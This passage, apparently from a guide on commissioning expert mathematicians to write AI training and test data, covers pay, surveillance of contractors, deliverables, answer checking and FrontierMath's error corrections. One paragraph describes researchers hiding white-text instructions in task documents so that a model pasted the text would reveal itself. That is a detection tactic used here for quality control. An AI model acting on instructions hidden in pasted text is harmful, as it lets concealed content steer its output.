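| Applied Mathematics Benchmark Specialist | PhD or doctoral study; a master's in exceptional cases | $61–77 an hour | Hourly |
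| IMO Experts | Olympiad problem writers, selectors, medallists and participants | $54–93 an hour | A fee for each accepted task |

These rates are modest for the trade. Fortune gave Mercor's average in January 2026 as $86 an hour, above the top of the usual range for mathematics, and finance experts could earn $150. *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, a Conversations with Tyler interview with Mercor's chief executive, gives the same $150 rate for poets. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) describes platforms recruiting professionals at $100 an hour or more, and a 2026 Advisor Perspectives headline reads *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* Someone budgeting for mathematicians should start from the listings, but a buyer who needs a working number theorist rather than any graduate may have to offer more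 than $75, since Rein and colleagues were paying about $95 three years earlier.

An hourly rate is also a poor guide to income. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of Lora Kelley's article for The New York Times, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each per day, or roughly an hour and a half of work at $86 an hour. Earnings vary widely, but the average is consistent with many contractors doing this work on the side or waiting for their next project.

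The form of pay affects the work as much as the amount does. Hourly pay gives an expert no reason to rush a difficult question, but it also rewards slowness, so the vendor has to monitor the time spent. An expert paid per accepted task earns nothing for rejected work. The advertisement for *IMO Experts* lists an hourly range, but under its terms payment depends on each "fully completed and accepted problem or review".

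Suppose an accepted answer earns a flat fee of $300. A writer who picks a fairly easy problem might finish in three hours with a 90% chance of acceptance, which averages $90 an hour. A harder problem that takes six hours and has a 50% chance of acceptance averages $25 an hour. Flat fees discourage experts from writing the hard questions the buyer most wants. Mercor's terms let the fee vary with difficulty and quality, which helps if reviewers judge difficulty well and tell the expert the fee before work starts. Paying an hourly rate up to a generous limit, plus a bonus for accepted answers, splits the risk more evenly. A later section adds up the full cost of an accepted answer, including reviewing and rejected work.

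### Working conditions that affect the answers

Mercor engages people as independent contractors and warns in its listings that projects can end early. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers about this kind of work for a March 2026 feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 later published in translation as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). A woman Dzieza calls Katya joined a Mercor project writing model answers and marking criteria. Two days later the project paused, and within days a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. On a later, almost identical project, she also had to find requests that made the model fail, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed at Mercor said that demands had grown while time limits and pay had shrunk.

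Most of these workers used false names because they feared retaliation, and those Dzieza profiles at length came from writing, television and retail. Mathematicians may have more bargaining power, but the contract terms in Mercor's mathematics listings also allow work to end suddenly. Anyone who stops a project also loses people who have just passed the test and learned the instructions.

Time limits can distort the figures a buyer relies on. Mercor used a program called Insightful to log work to the second, and workers could lose pay for time it classed as unproductive. A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris turned it off while reading instructions and again when a task overran, then kept working unpaid. The log would understate how long such a task took, and a manager who based the next limit on those logs would set it too low. A retail specialist whose limit fell from eight hours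 to three and a half turned off the tracker and consulted chatbots. The companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and to stop people from using AI.

This kind of monitoring is especially unreliable for mathematics, because someone thinking about a proof or working on paper may not touch the keyboard for half an hour. Giving experts questions with known answers tests their work without monitoring their screens, but it cannot confirm the hours they bill.

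Secrecy also affects quality, because an expert who does not know what a model can already do has to guess which steps need explaining. Managers did not tell Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for, and workers' contracts forbade them to discuss the client even with colleagues. A developer has good reasons to hide its plans, but it can show experts what the model can do, without giving its own name, by sharing a few of the model's failed attempts.

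The monitoring has led to five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The privacy group noyb announced them on October 27, 2026, in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the complaints challenge third-party tracking and identity checks on Outlier and allege that some workers got no answer when they asked for their data. Scale told Reuters that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate", that it discloses its practices and requires consent, and that its tools prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and keep payments accurate. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

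In *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, Popular AI (2026) examined Scale's August 19, 2026 notice on screen monitoring. On monitored projects, the tool captures a worker's screen about once a minute. An automated detection can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture. Workers may refuse monitoring, but they then cannot do paid work on those projects. Scale states in the notice that its GDPR basis for the monitoring is its "legitimate interests" rather than consent, although it publicly emphasizes consent. Before agreeing to such a tool, a buyer should ask whether a person reviews each detection before anyone loses pay.

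Moneywise reports open cases alleging that Mercor misclassifies its workers as contractors, because it controls their work as an employer would. If a court agreed, Mercor could have to provide employment protections and cover the associated costs, and its prices would probably rise.

Mercor's larger legal trouble began in March 2026, when attackers got in through a malicious version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library. Mercor confirmed that it was affected, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by a law firm suing the company, cites public reports and court filings that put the stolen data at several terabytes. Workers had filed at least seven class actions by April 22, according to Bindley's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (2026) in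 The Wall Street Journal. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists the case as an AI incident and mentions AI proctoring and screenshot software among the systems involved. Identity checks and recorded interviews help vendors screen experts, but they also leave vendors with data that would be very damaging if stolen.

The same systems also held clients' secrets. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, because the attackers may have obtained details of how the developers train their models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A vendor's ownership can also worry clients. OpenAI and Google stopped working with Scale AI after Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025, Kim reports. A competitor could use a list of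 questions that a model cannot answer to find that model's weaknesses, so a buyer should send each vendor only the questions that vendor is working on and keep the test set somewhere else.

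## What the expert is asked to write

A hired expert can write a final answer, a worked solution, a record of their thinking, a list of marking criteria, or a proof that a computer can check. The buyer should choose among these before setting the pay, because they take very different amounts of work and support different kinds of training.

| Deliverable | Effort for the expert | How to check it | Training it allows |
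|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Solving the question | Compare it with a second expert's answer | Reinforcement learning with checkable answers |
| Worked solution | Solving it and justifying each step in writing | A specialist reads every step | Supervised fine-tuning, or hints for a model that is stuck |
| Record of the thinking | Solving it aloud or in notes, then tidying the record | Check the mathematics; nobody can confirm that the record is faithful | Supervised fine-tuning on the search as well as the result |
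| Marking criteria | Solving it, then listing what a good answer must contain | Several experts mark the same answers and compare scores | Reinforcement learning on questions with no single final answer |
| Computer-checkable proof | Translating the question and every step into a formal language | A program checks the proof and a person checks the translation | Reinforcement learning in which the proof checker gives the reward |

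Most of the effort on a hard question goes into solving it, so writing out the solution adds relatively little work. If a buyer asks only for the final answer and a second expert disagrees with it, reviewers have no reasoning to check. A worked solution is therefore a sensible minimum to ask for.

Generalists can write some reference answers. In November 2026 Mercor invited the science journalist John Horgan to join a pool of generalists who write questions and reference answers for $40 to $70 an hour. The work requires no particular credential. Horgan (2026) contrasts this pay with the $185 to $400 an hour that Handshake offered the mathematician Michael Harris, in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*

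### An equation with an incomplete answer

The chip maker NVIDIA took the 50 problems for *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, its study of solutions by competition solvers, from an online mathematics forum. One of them asks for all integer solutions of $x^2 + 2y^2 = z^2$. The printed answer uses three integers $a$, $b$ and $k$, with $b$ odd and no factor common to $a$ and $b$:

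$$x = |2a^2 - b^2|k, \qquad y = 2abk, \qquad z = (2a^2 + b^2)k$$

Substitution confirms that every triple of this form is a solution. Leaving out the shared factor $k^2$,

$$(2a^2 - b^2)^2 + 2(2ab)^2 = 4a^4 + 4a^2b^2 + b^4 = (2a^2 + b^2)^2$$

But substitution cannot show that the formula gives every solution, and the formula misses every solution in which $x$ and $z$ have opposite signs. For example, the triple $(-1, 0, 1)$ solves the equation, since $1 + 0 = 1$, but the formula cannot produce it. To get $z = 1$, $k$ must be positive, because $2a^2 + b^2$ is positive, and a positive $k$ makes $x$ positive too. A program that compared a complete answer with the printed one would therefore mark the complete answer wrong.

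A full derivation shows where the mistake came in. Take a solution with $z$ positive and no factor common to all three numbers.

1. $x$ and $z$ are both odd. They have the same parity because $z^2 - x^2 = 2y^2$ is even. If both were even, $2y^2$ would be a multiple of 4, so $y$ would be even too, and all three would share the factor 2.
2. Let $m = (z - x)/2$ and $n = (z + x)/2$. These are whole numbers, neither is negative, and $y^2 = 2mn$.
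3. $m$ and $n$ have no common factor. A prime dividing both would divide $x = n - m$ and $z = m + n$, and its square would divide $y^2$, so it would divide $y$ as well.
4. $y$ is even because $y^2 = 2mn$. Writing $y = 2w$ gives $mn = 2w^2$. Two numbers with no common factor whose product is twice a square must be $2a^2$ and $b^2$ in some order, with $b$ odd.
5. Therefore $z = 2a^2 + b^2$ and $y = 2ab$, where $a$ may be negative. If $n = 2a^2$, then $x = 2a^2 - b^2$. If $m = 2a^2$, then $x = b^2 - 2a^2$.

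The last step allows both signs for $x$, but the absolute value bars discard one of them. The corrected answer is $x = \pm(2a^2 - b^2)k$, with $y$ and $z$ as before. Only deleting the bars would give $(-1, 0, 1)$ but lose $(1, 0, 1)$. Alternatively, the question could ask only for positive integers, and the printed formula would then be complete with $a$, $b$ and $k$ positive.

With either repair, the answer is still a formula, which is awkward to mark by program because many formulas correctly describe the same set of solutions. To allow automatic marking, the expert could instead ask: "How many ordered triples of integers $(x, y, z)$ satisfy $x^2 + 2y^2 = z^2$ with $1 \le z \le 10$? Include zero and negative values of $x$ and $y$. Triples that differ only in sign count as different. Give one whole number."

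The answer is 36. With $y = 0$, each of the ten values of $z$ allows $x = z$ and $x = -z$, which makes 20 triples. The only solutions with $x$ and $y$ both positive are $(1, 2, 3)$, $(2, 4, 6)$, $(7, 4, 9)$ and $(3, 6, 9)$, and each has four choices of sign, which makes 16 more. No solution has $x = 0$, because $2y^2$ is never a nonzero square. Anyone who relied on the printed formula would answer 18.

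A drawback of the new question is that a model can find 36 by trying every value, without learning the general method. A higher limit on $z$ would make this harder unless the model can run code. The worked solution should still contain the full derivation, so that the buyer has the method as well as the number.

### Criteria and formal proofs for the same equation

Someone who wants to train on the original "find all" question can ask the expert for marking criteria. The handbook for the six experts who wrote criteria for *ARISE-RL* (2026) required each criterion to be a single claim that a marker can verify independently, with an explicit pass condition. For the equation, an expert might write three criteria: the answer gives a formula whose triples all solve the equation (weight 1), it proves that no other kinds of solution exist (weight 2), and it includes solutions where $x$ and $z$ have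 opposite signs (weight 1).

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes how to turn such a list into a training reward. A model judge scores each criterion, the program rescales the score $s_r$ to lie between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average weighted by importance $w_r$:

$$R = \frac{\sum_r w_r s_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

An answer with the right formula for positive $x$ and half of the proof would earn $(1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5$, whereas a strict comparison of final answers would give it 0. However, the expert may list the steps of their own solution instead of what any solution needs. A criterion such as "shows that $x$ and $z$ are odd" would penalise a correct proof that starts from the geometry of an ellipse. To prevent this, *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how models mark university-level proofs, instructed its 48 expert markers to give full credit to any complete proof, whatever its method. On their scale,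 a proof with a fundamental logical failure scored 0.25, and one with a lapse in presentation scored 0.9. The human marking took more than 1,000 hours.

For a computer-checkable proof, the expert writes the statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, so that a program can verify every step. This would have exposed the error in NVIDIA's answer, because the claim that the printed formula gives all integer solutions is false and so can't be proved. But if the expert mistranslated the problem by declaring $x$, $y$ and $z$ as natural numbers, which are never negative, the claim would become true, and the program would accept a proof of a different problem. *FormalProofBench* (2026), a set of 200 graduate-level problems, used experienced Lean writers and had at least one other person check each statement for this kind of mistranslation.

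Experts no longer have to write all of the formal proof themselves. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), an AI agent formalised two research-level proofs in about 50 and 30 hours, for roughly $1,200 and $750, while one mathematician reviewed its progress for about 20 minutes a day. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) reports solving ten problems from a different set, at an average of $118 and two hours each, and failing to solve 13 others. The expert's time is therefore probably best spent on the statement to be proved.

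### What the instructions should require

Mercor's *Applied Mathematics Benchmark Specialist* listing requires the writer to supply, for each question, one correct answer, nine plausible wrong ones, a step-by-step solution, a difficulty rating, and one to five references from sources such as peer-reviewed journals. The question must be unambiguous and contain all the information needed to solve it.

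The nine wrong answers are the most debatable part. Good ones come from real mistakes. For the counting question, 18 comes from missing the opposite signs, 16 from forgetting that $y$ can be zero, and 4 from counting only positive numbers. But inventing nine takes time, and a list of options lets a model guess. A model that chooses at random among ten options has a 57% chance ($1 - 0.9^8$) of being right at least once in eight attempts, so more than half of the questions it cannot do would look solved. For training, it is usually better to ask for a number without giving options.

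The instructions should also require the writer to state conventions and the form of the answer. For the equation, the conventions include whether zero and negative numbers count and whether order matters. In physics, they include units and definitions, such as the energy convention whose omission changed one audited answer by a factor of four. The form might be "an exact fraction in lowest terms" or "metres per second, to three significant figures". A useful test is to show a colleague only the question and ask what a valid answer would look like before they try to solve it.

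Asking for a solution with "clear steps" is too vague. The writer should give a reason for every inference, name any theorem used, and check that its conditions hold. For example, step 4 of the derivation above fails without step 3, since 4 and 8 multiply to twice a square and neither is an odd square. A mathematician reading quickly might supply the missing condition without noticing, so reviewers should deliberately look for such omissions. Mercor also asks for concise steps, which conflicts with this advice because experts already tend to omit steps that a model needs.

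References let a reviewer check a quoted theorem, and may reveal that the question is already public. Requiring at least one per question makes less sense for the equation, which can be solved with only school algebra and prime factors. In such cases, the writer would have to add a reference that the solution doesn't need. It would be better to require a source for every result the solution uses without proof, and a separate statement of where the question came from.

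### Recording how the expert thinks

Worked solutions usually leave out false starts and the order in which the steps were discovered. NVIDIA's team tried to recover both by having its volunteers' solutions revised three times. For the first version, the volunteers documented their thinking in detail but were told not to imitate the style of reasoning models. The second version had labelled phases, including a "But wait..." where an approach failed. The third added simple special cases near the start, and the fourth put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them. In a geometry problem, for example, a model might find that angles $A$ and $B$ are equal, then $B$ and $C$, before concluding that the triangle is equilateral, while a person writing afterwards tends to state the conclusion first.

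The average length rose from 2,679 to 3,171 tokens (the short pieces into which a model splits text), but a model trained on any of the four versions reasoned less well than one trained on examples written by another model. One reason may be that the volunteers were still rearranging finished solutions into a plausible order of discovery, rather than recording their thinking as they solved the problems.

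Recording people while they work avoids this. In *REL*, Simonds and Lau (2024) built 100 worked solutions to AIME problems this way. A solver talked through each problem while speech-to-text software transcribed it, and someone then corrected the transcription errors and added some structure. In one problem, a frog starts on lily pad 1 and jumps forward one or two pads with equal probability. The solver must find the probability that it visits pad 7, write it as a fraction $p/q$ in lowest terms, and give $p + q$.

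The solver in the transcript first misunderstands the row of pads, then corrects the mistake. The solver next suspects that the problem involves a Markov chain (a process in which the next step depends only on the present position) and wonders whether there is a simpler method. A textbook would probably begin with the relation $P_n = (P_{n-1} + P_{n-2})/2$, which leads to 43/64 and the answer 107. The transcript also shows why the solver tried that relation.

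Next, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini, expanded the transcript with brainstorming, reflection and checks, keeping the solver's general route. If the solver had gone wrong, the model kept the flawed reasoning, added a moment of realisation, and continued with a correct argument taken from a verified AIME solution. A person then joined the pieces and replaced superficial checks with real ones. Simonds and Lau also tried to keep human algebra mistakes out of the data, because in early tests models trained on them began to make errors in calculations they had previously got right.

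The finished text is therefore only partly a record of human thinking, and some of the discoveries it describes never happened. Simonds and Lau describe the solvers as graduate-level mathematics students but identify the first author as the annotator in a footnote, so the method may depend on one person's habits. They also report a tenfold gain in efficiency without saying how long either method took.

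When a model expands a transcript, it can also remove what made the recording valuable. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that think-alouds written by models were too coherent, wordy and confident compared with those of real students. Raw speech, by contrast, can be too sparse. For *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), people without special training talked through puzzles. The 1,346 usable transcripts had a median length of only 326 words, and just 507 of them reached a correct answer. Experts would do better on questions in their field, but Simonds and Lau's solver also struggled to put intuitive steps into words. A buyer should keep the audio and the unedited transcript so that a reviewer can tell which ideas came from the expert.

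Software can handle much of the transcription. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, recorded 640 people playing a number game, transcribed the recordings automatically, and used a program to chart the paths each person tried. The program's charts agreed only moderately with human-made ones, even though every move in the game is simple arithmetic.

### Writing from scratch or correcting a draft

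Giving the expert a model's draft instead of a blank page may save time, depending on how good the draft is. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) cites research on translation in which good machine drafts reduced the work and bad ones could take longer to fix than translating from scratch. Even decent suggestions may save no time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label themes in conversations. On the main dataset, people without help took 54 seconds per item, and those who saw a model's suggestions took 66 to 91 seconds, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were.

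For questions chosen because a model gets them wrong, the draft usually contains a serious error, and people find such errors hard to see. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. They rejected fewer wrong values when they also had to supply the correct ones. An expert is in the same position, since rejecting a draft means writing the solution. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

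AI answers also sway specialists. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then again after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's help corrected 110 wrong answers, but 23 correct ones became wrong. When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where the sources seemed to support the AI's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they didn't.

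Seeing the suggestion at the start may be worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped, but a buyer cannot rely on it to keep an AI's errors out of an answer key.

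Drafts also make experts' errors less independent. If two experts correct the same draft and both overlook a mistake in it, their agreement looks like confirmation. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a model's suggestions chose labels closer to the model's own, and the model scored higher when tested against those labels. That task was subjective, so the effect may be weaker where an answer is provably right or wrong. Still, nobody should use a model's draft to write the reference answers for a test of that model.

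A reasonable compromise is to have the expert solve the question and record a final answer before seeing any draft from the model. The model can then help write out the steps, which is the tedious part. If the expert wants to change the answer after reading the draft, the team should keep both answers and send the question to someone who has seen neither.

### Experts who use AI against the rules

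An expert can also consult a model without telling anyone. The best direct evidence comes from ordinary research participants. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the histories of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and matched them to 712,930 submissions on Prolific. About 68% of the participants had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but they used it for only 1% of submissions. The 5% who used it most accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

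The 1% figure is probably too low for expert work. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI assistance on longer and better-paid tasks, but they excluded tasks over two hours. They also had no records from the other chatbots that most participants used. Workers were almost never penalized. In 60 assisted submissions, the instructions visible in the chat explicitly banned AI, and all 60 workers were paid.

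Rates of AI use also depend heavily on where a team recruits. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on two platforms in 2025 and suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They mainly looked for participants who had copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere. These figures are estimates, because they had no proof of who had used AI. No one on Prolific admitted to it, even though they promised that the answer would not affect pay. When they blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

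Programs that detect AI-written text have become good at not flagging human writing. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), the commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, though the share of AI-rewritten abstracts it missed varied greatly with the model used. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that Pangram caught more than 90% of reviews written almost entirely by AI, but that both Pangram and GPTZero labelled some human reviews as AI-generated when a model had only polished them. An expert who writes in a second language and uses a model to correct the grammar could therefore lose pay.

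People notice some model-written answers without detection software. Of 100 researchers surveyed for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 had seen responses they believed a model had written, and the share was higher among the most experienced. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a pilot in which an annotator was caught using a model. The researchers then added warnings and hid instructions in white text, which a model would read if someone pasted in the whole document. The hidden instructions don't catch an expert who retypes the question.

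None of these methods can identify the source of a bare number. A text detector cannot judge choices, ratings or exact answers, such as a reference answer of 36, and half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved answers of these kinds. A team that collects its model's failures can also compare an expert's answers with the model's wrong answers, which it already has. If an expert repeatedly submits the same wrong answers as the model, the most likely explanations are copying and a shared misconception. A short call in which the expert explains one of the solutions should help to distinguish between them.

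## Checking that the expert's answer is right

An expert can write an answer entirely on their own and still get it wrong, so other experts have to check it before a developer trains or tests a model with it. A thorough check has six steps, and the question about $x^2 + 2y^2 = z^2$ from the previous section shows what each can catch. Suppose its writer had submitted a hasty version, "How many ordered triples of integers satisfy the equation with $z \le 10$?", and had trusted the printed formula, which gives 18.

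1. Review the question. A reviewer who hasn't seen the answer looks for missing conditions. Here $z$ has no lower limit, so $(1, 0, -1)$, $(2, 0, -2)$ and endless other triples count, and the question has no finite answer. The writer adds $1 \le z$.
2. Solve it again, blind. A second expert receives only the corrected question and gets 36.
3. Compare the answers. 36 and 18 plainly differ, but other cases need more care, because equal answers can be written in different forms.
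4. Adjudicate. A third expert receives both solutions, without names, and looks for the point where they part. The triple $(-1, 0, 1)$, which the formula misses, shows that 18 is too low. The adjudicator then confirms 36 by listing the triples.
5. Repair the item or remove it. Changing 18 to 36 is not enough, because the worked solution still contains the false formula. A repair can introduce a new mistake, so the repaired item goes back to step 2. If nobody can fix a question without changing what it tests, the team removes it.
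6. Audit a random sample of the accepted items. New experts solve them blind, and the team counts the errors that the earlier steps missed.

Teams are most tempted to shorten step 2, because solving the question without seeing the writer's solution can take as long as the original solve. Teams that do usually have the second expert read and approve the writer's solution instead.

### Why the second expert should solve before reading

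Someone who reads a solution first tends to follow the writer's approach. They can check the algebra of the printed formula and find no error, because the missing solutions aren't written down. Someone who starts from the question alone has to decide which signs $x$ can take, and has a fair chance of noticing that it can be positive or negative.

Mistakes by readers are also harder to detect, because two readers who both overlook an error will both write "no error", while two solvers who both go wrong usually arrive at different numbers, which alerts the team.

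Suppose one in five submitted answers is wrong. A second expert solves each question without seeing the writer's answer, is right 80% of the time, and repeats the writer's wrong answer in a tenth of the cases where both err. About 0.6% of the answers they agree on would then be wrong. A reader who checks the writer's answer instead, and approves every correct one, would have to catch 97.5% of the wrong ones to do as well. Beck and colleagues found that people checking emissions tables caught 82% of simple slips and 31% of subtler errors. At those rates, about 4% and 15% of the approved answers, respectively, would be wrong. Experts would presumably do better in their own field, but catching 97.5% of wrong answers by reading someone else's proofs would still be hard.

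More direct experience comes from *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of whether models can find the first wrong step in a solution. To label 3,400 model-written solutions, the team hired people with doctoral-level mathematics and made them pass an exam. These annotators only had to read the solutions, but they reported hesitating whenever they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves, which slowed them down and made their labels worse. The team then gave them reference solutions. The annotators' reports suggest that readers judge poorly until they know how to solve the problem, although the team did not compare reading with blind solving. Provid­ing a reference solution also isn't possible for a team checking a new expert answer, because it doesn't have a trusted solution yet.

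A blind solve confirms the final answer but not the steps. Zheng and colleagues examined model solutions that reached the right answer and found that the share with a wrong step rose from 3.5% on the school problems of GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. Experts in 2026 should make fewer such errors than models from 2024, but a developer who wants to train on the worked solution still needs someone to read it. The second expert can read the writer's solution after submitting their own answer. By then they know where the difficulty is and will look there.

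### How far to trust agreement

Suppose each of two experts is right with probability $p$, independently of the other, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer with probability $c$. They agree on the right answer with probability $p^2$ and on a wrong one with probability $(1-p)^2c$. The share of agreed answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)^2c}{p^2 + (1-p)^2c}$$

Suppose two people answer a question independently and agree. If each is right 80% of the time, and they give the same wrong answer in 10% of the cases where both err, the chance that their shared answer is wrong is 0.004/0.644, or about 0.6%. If each is right only half the time, and they give the same wrong answer in 30% of the cases where both err, the chance is 0.075/0.325, or about 23%.

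| Each expert is right | Same wrong answer in 10% of joint errors | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 0.6% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| 65% of the time | 2.8% | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| 50% of the time | 9.1% | 23% | 33% |

The experts' accuracy matters most, and the team can roughly estimate it from how often the experts agree. They agree on 64% of the questions in the 80% example and on 33% in the 50% example. If the experts agree on only a third of the questions, the team should not assume that the agreed answers are correct.

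The form of the answer strongly affects $c$. On a yes-or-no question, any two wrong answers are the same, so the experts who are each right 80% of the time would be wrong on 5.9% of the answers they agreed on. Wrong answers are more likely to differ when the answer is a large whole number, but some questions have a tempting wrong answer, such as 18 for the equation. Similar training or a shared draft also raises $c$.

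The formula also assumes that the experts' errors are independent, which is too optimistic because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Suppose the 80% is an average of 95% on the easy half of the questions and 65% on the hard half. With $c$ at 10%, the share of agreed answers that are wrong rises only from 0.6% to 0.9% overall. But it is 2.8% on the hard half, and developers mostly send experts questions from that half.

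Selecting questions because a model failed them raises the share of wrong answers among those the writers submit. If a third of the submitted answers are wrong and the second expert is still right 80% of the time, about 1.2% of the agreed answers will be wrong, twice the original figure. That is still far below a third, so the second solve is worth paying for.

### What to do when the experts disagree

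The easiest response is to discard every question on which the two experts disagree. In the 80% example, this would remove 36 of every 100 questions, including 32 that one expert answered correctly. The discarded questions would also tend to be the hard ones, which are the reason for hiring experts.

A third blind solver can let the team keep most of the questions on which the first two experts disagree. If the team accepts any answer that two of the three experts share, and the third expert is as good as the others, it keeps 91% of the questions instead of 64%, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 0.6% to 1.3%. About 3% of the accepted answers that needed a third solver are wrong, nearly five times the rate among those the first two agreed on, so the team should record how it settled each answer and audit the disputed ones more heavily.

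On the remaining 9% of questions, all three experts give different answers, but one of them is nearly always right. For these questions, an adjudicator who reads the three solutions side by side is more useful than a fourth solver. The adjudicator must be free to reject all three, especially when the experts are weak. If two experts are each right half the time, both are wrong in about a quarter of their disagreements.

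Zheng and colleagues had three annotators look for the first error in each solution. If the three did not all agree, the team added a fourth annotator, and then a fifth if needed, until three gave the same result. The team dropped about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five annotators agreed. Among the solutions it kept, those to harder problems needed more annotators.

| Source of the problems | Solutions with an error: first three agreed | Solutions with an error: needed all five | Correct solutions: first three agreed |
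|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% |

These figures imply an average of 3.5 annotators per faulty solution for GSM8K problems and 3.8 for Omni-MATH problems. The difference is small partly because the averages exclude the dropped solutions, each of which five people had annotated.

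The high agreement on correct solutions is less reassuring than it looks, because annotators who overlook a mistake give the same answer, "no error", as those who find the solution sound. Annotators who spot a mistake can disagree about which step it starts in, so the two columns don't measure quite the same thing.

In under 1% of cases, the annotators agreed that a solution had no error even though its final answer differed from the reference answer. Most of these came from the Olympiad-level problems. Zheng and colleagues dropped them, which was reasonable for their purpose. A team building an answer key should instead look at such cases first, because the key may well be wrong when three specialists approve a solution that contradicts it.

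### FrontierMath: faults in 147 of 350 problems

Epoch AI built its FrontierMath test with over 60 mathematicians, including professors, Olympiad question writers and Fields medallists (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). The problems were new and unpublished, and a specialist would typically need hours or days to solve one. A program checks each answer. The answers are usually large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right.

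Expert mathematicians then reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch AI had a random subsample reviewed a second time and found that about 1 problem in 20 had an error that needed correcting. Besiroglu and colleagues considered this error rate comparable to that of other major machine-learning test sets, and planned more expert review and larger rewards for people who reported errors.

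Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the original estimate of the benchmark's error rate as 7% and lists three kinds of error: a fatal ambiguity in the problem, a fault in the answer key, and a fault in the program that checks answers. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems at the time, but used 10% as a cautious estimate.

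In January 2026, the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded faults in two problems of Tier 4, the research-level part of the test. One had a faulty checking program, and after Epoch AI fixed it, five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 turned out to have solved the problem. The other had an error in its problem statement. Epoch AI corrected it and re-ran every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and only two got the new version right. Epoch AI also fixed a misstated public problem. Several models, which had only the text to go on, had been giving the right answer to the question as written. Someone who knew what the author meant could easily have missed the mistake.

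On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. Epoch AI released version 2 on June 12, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the totals.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
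| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

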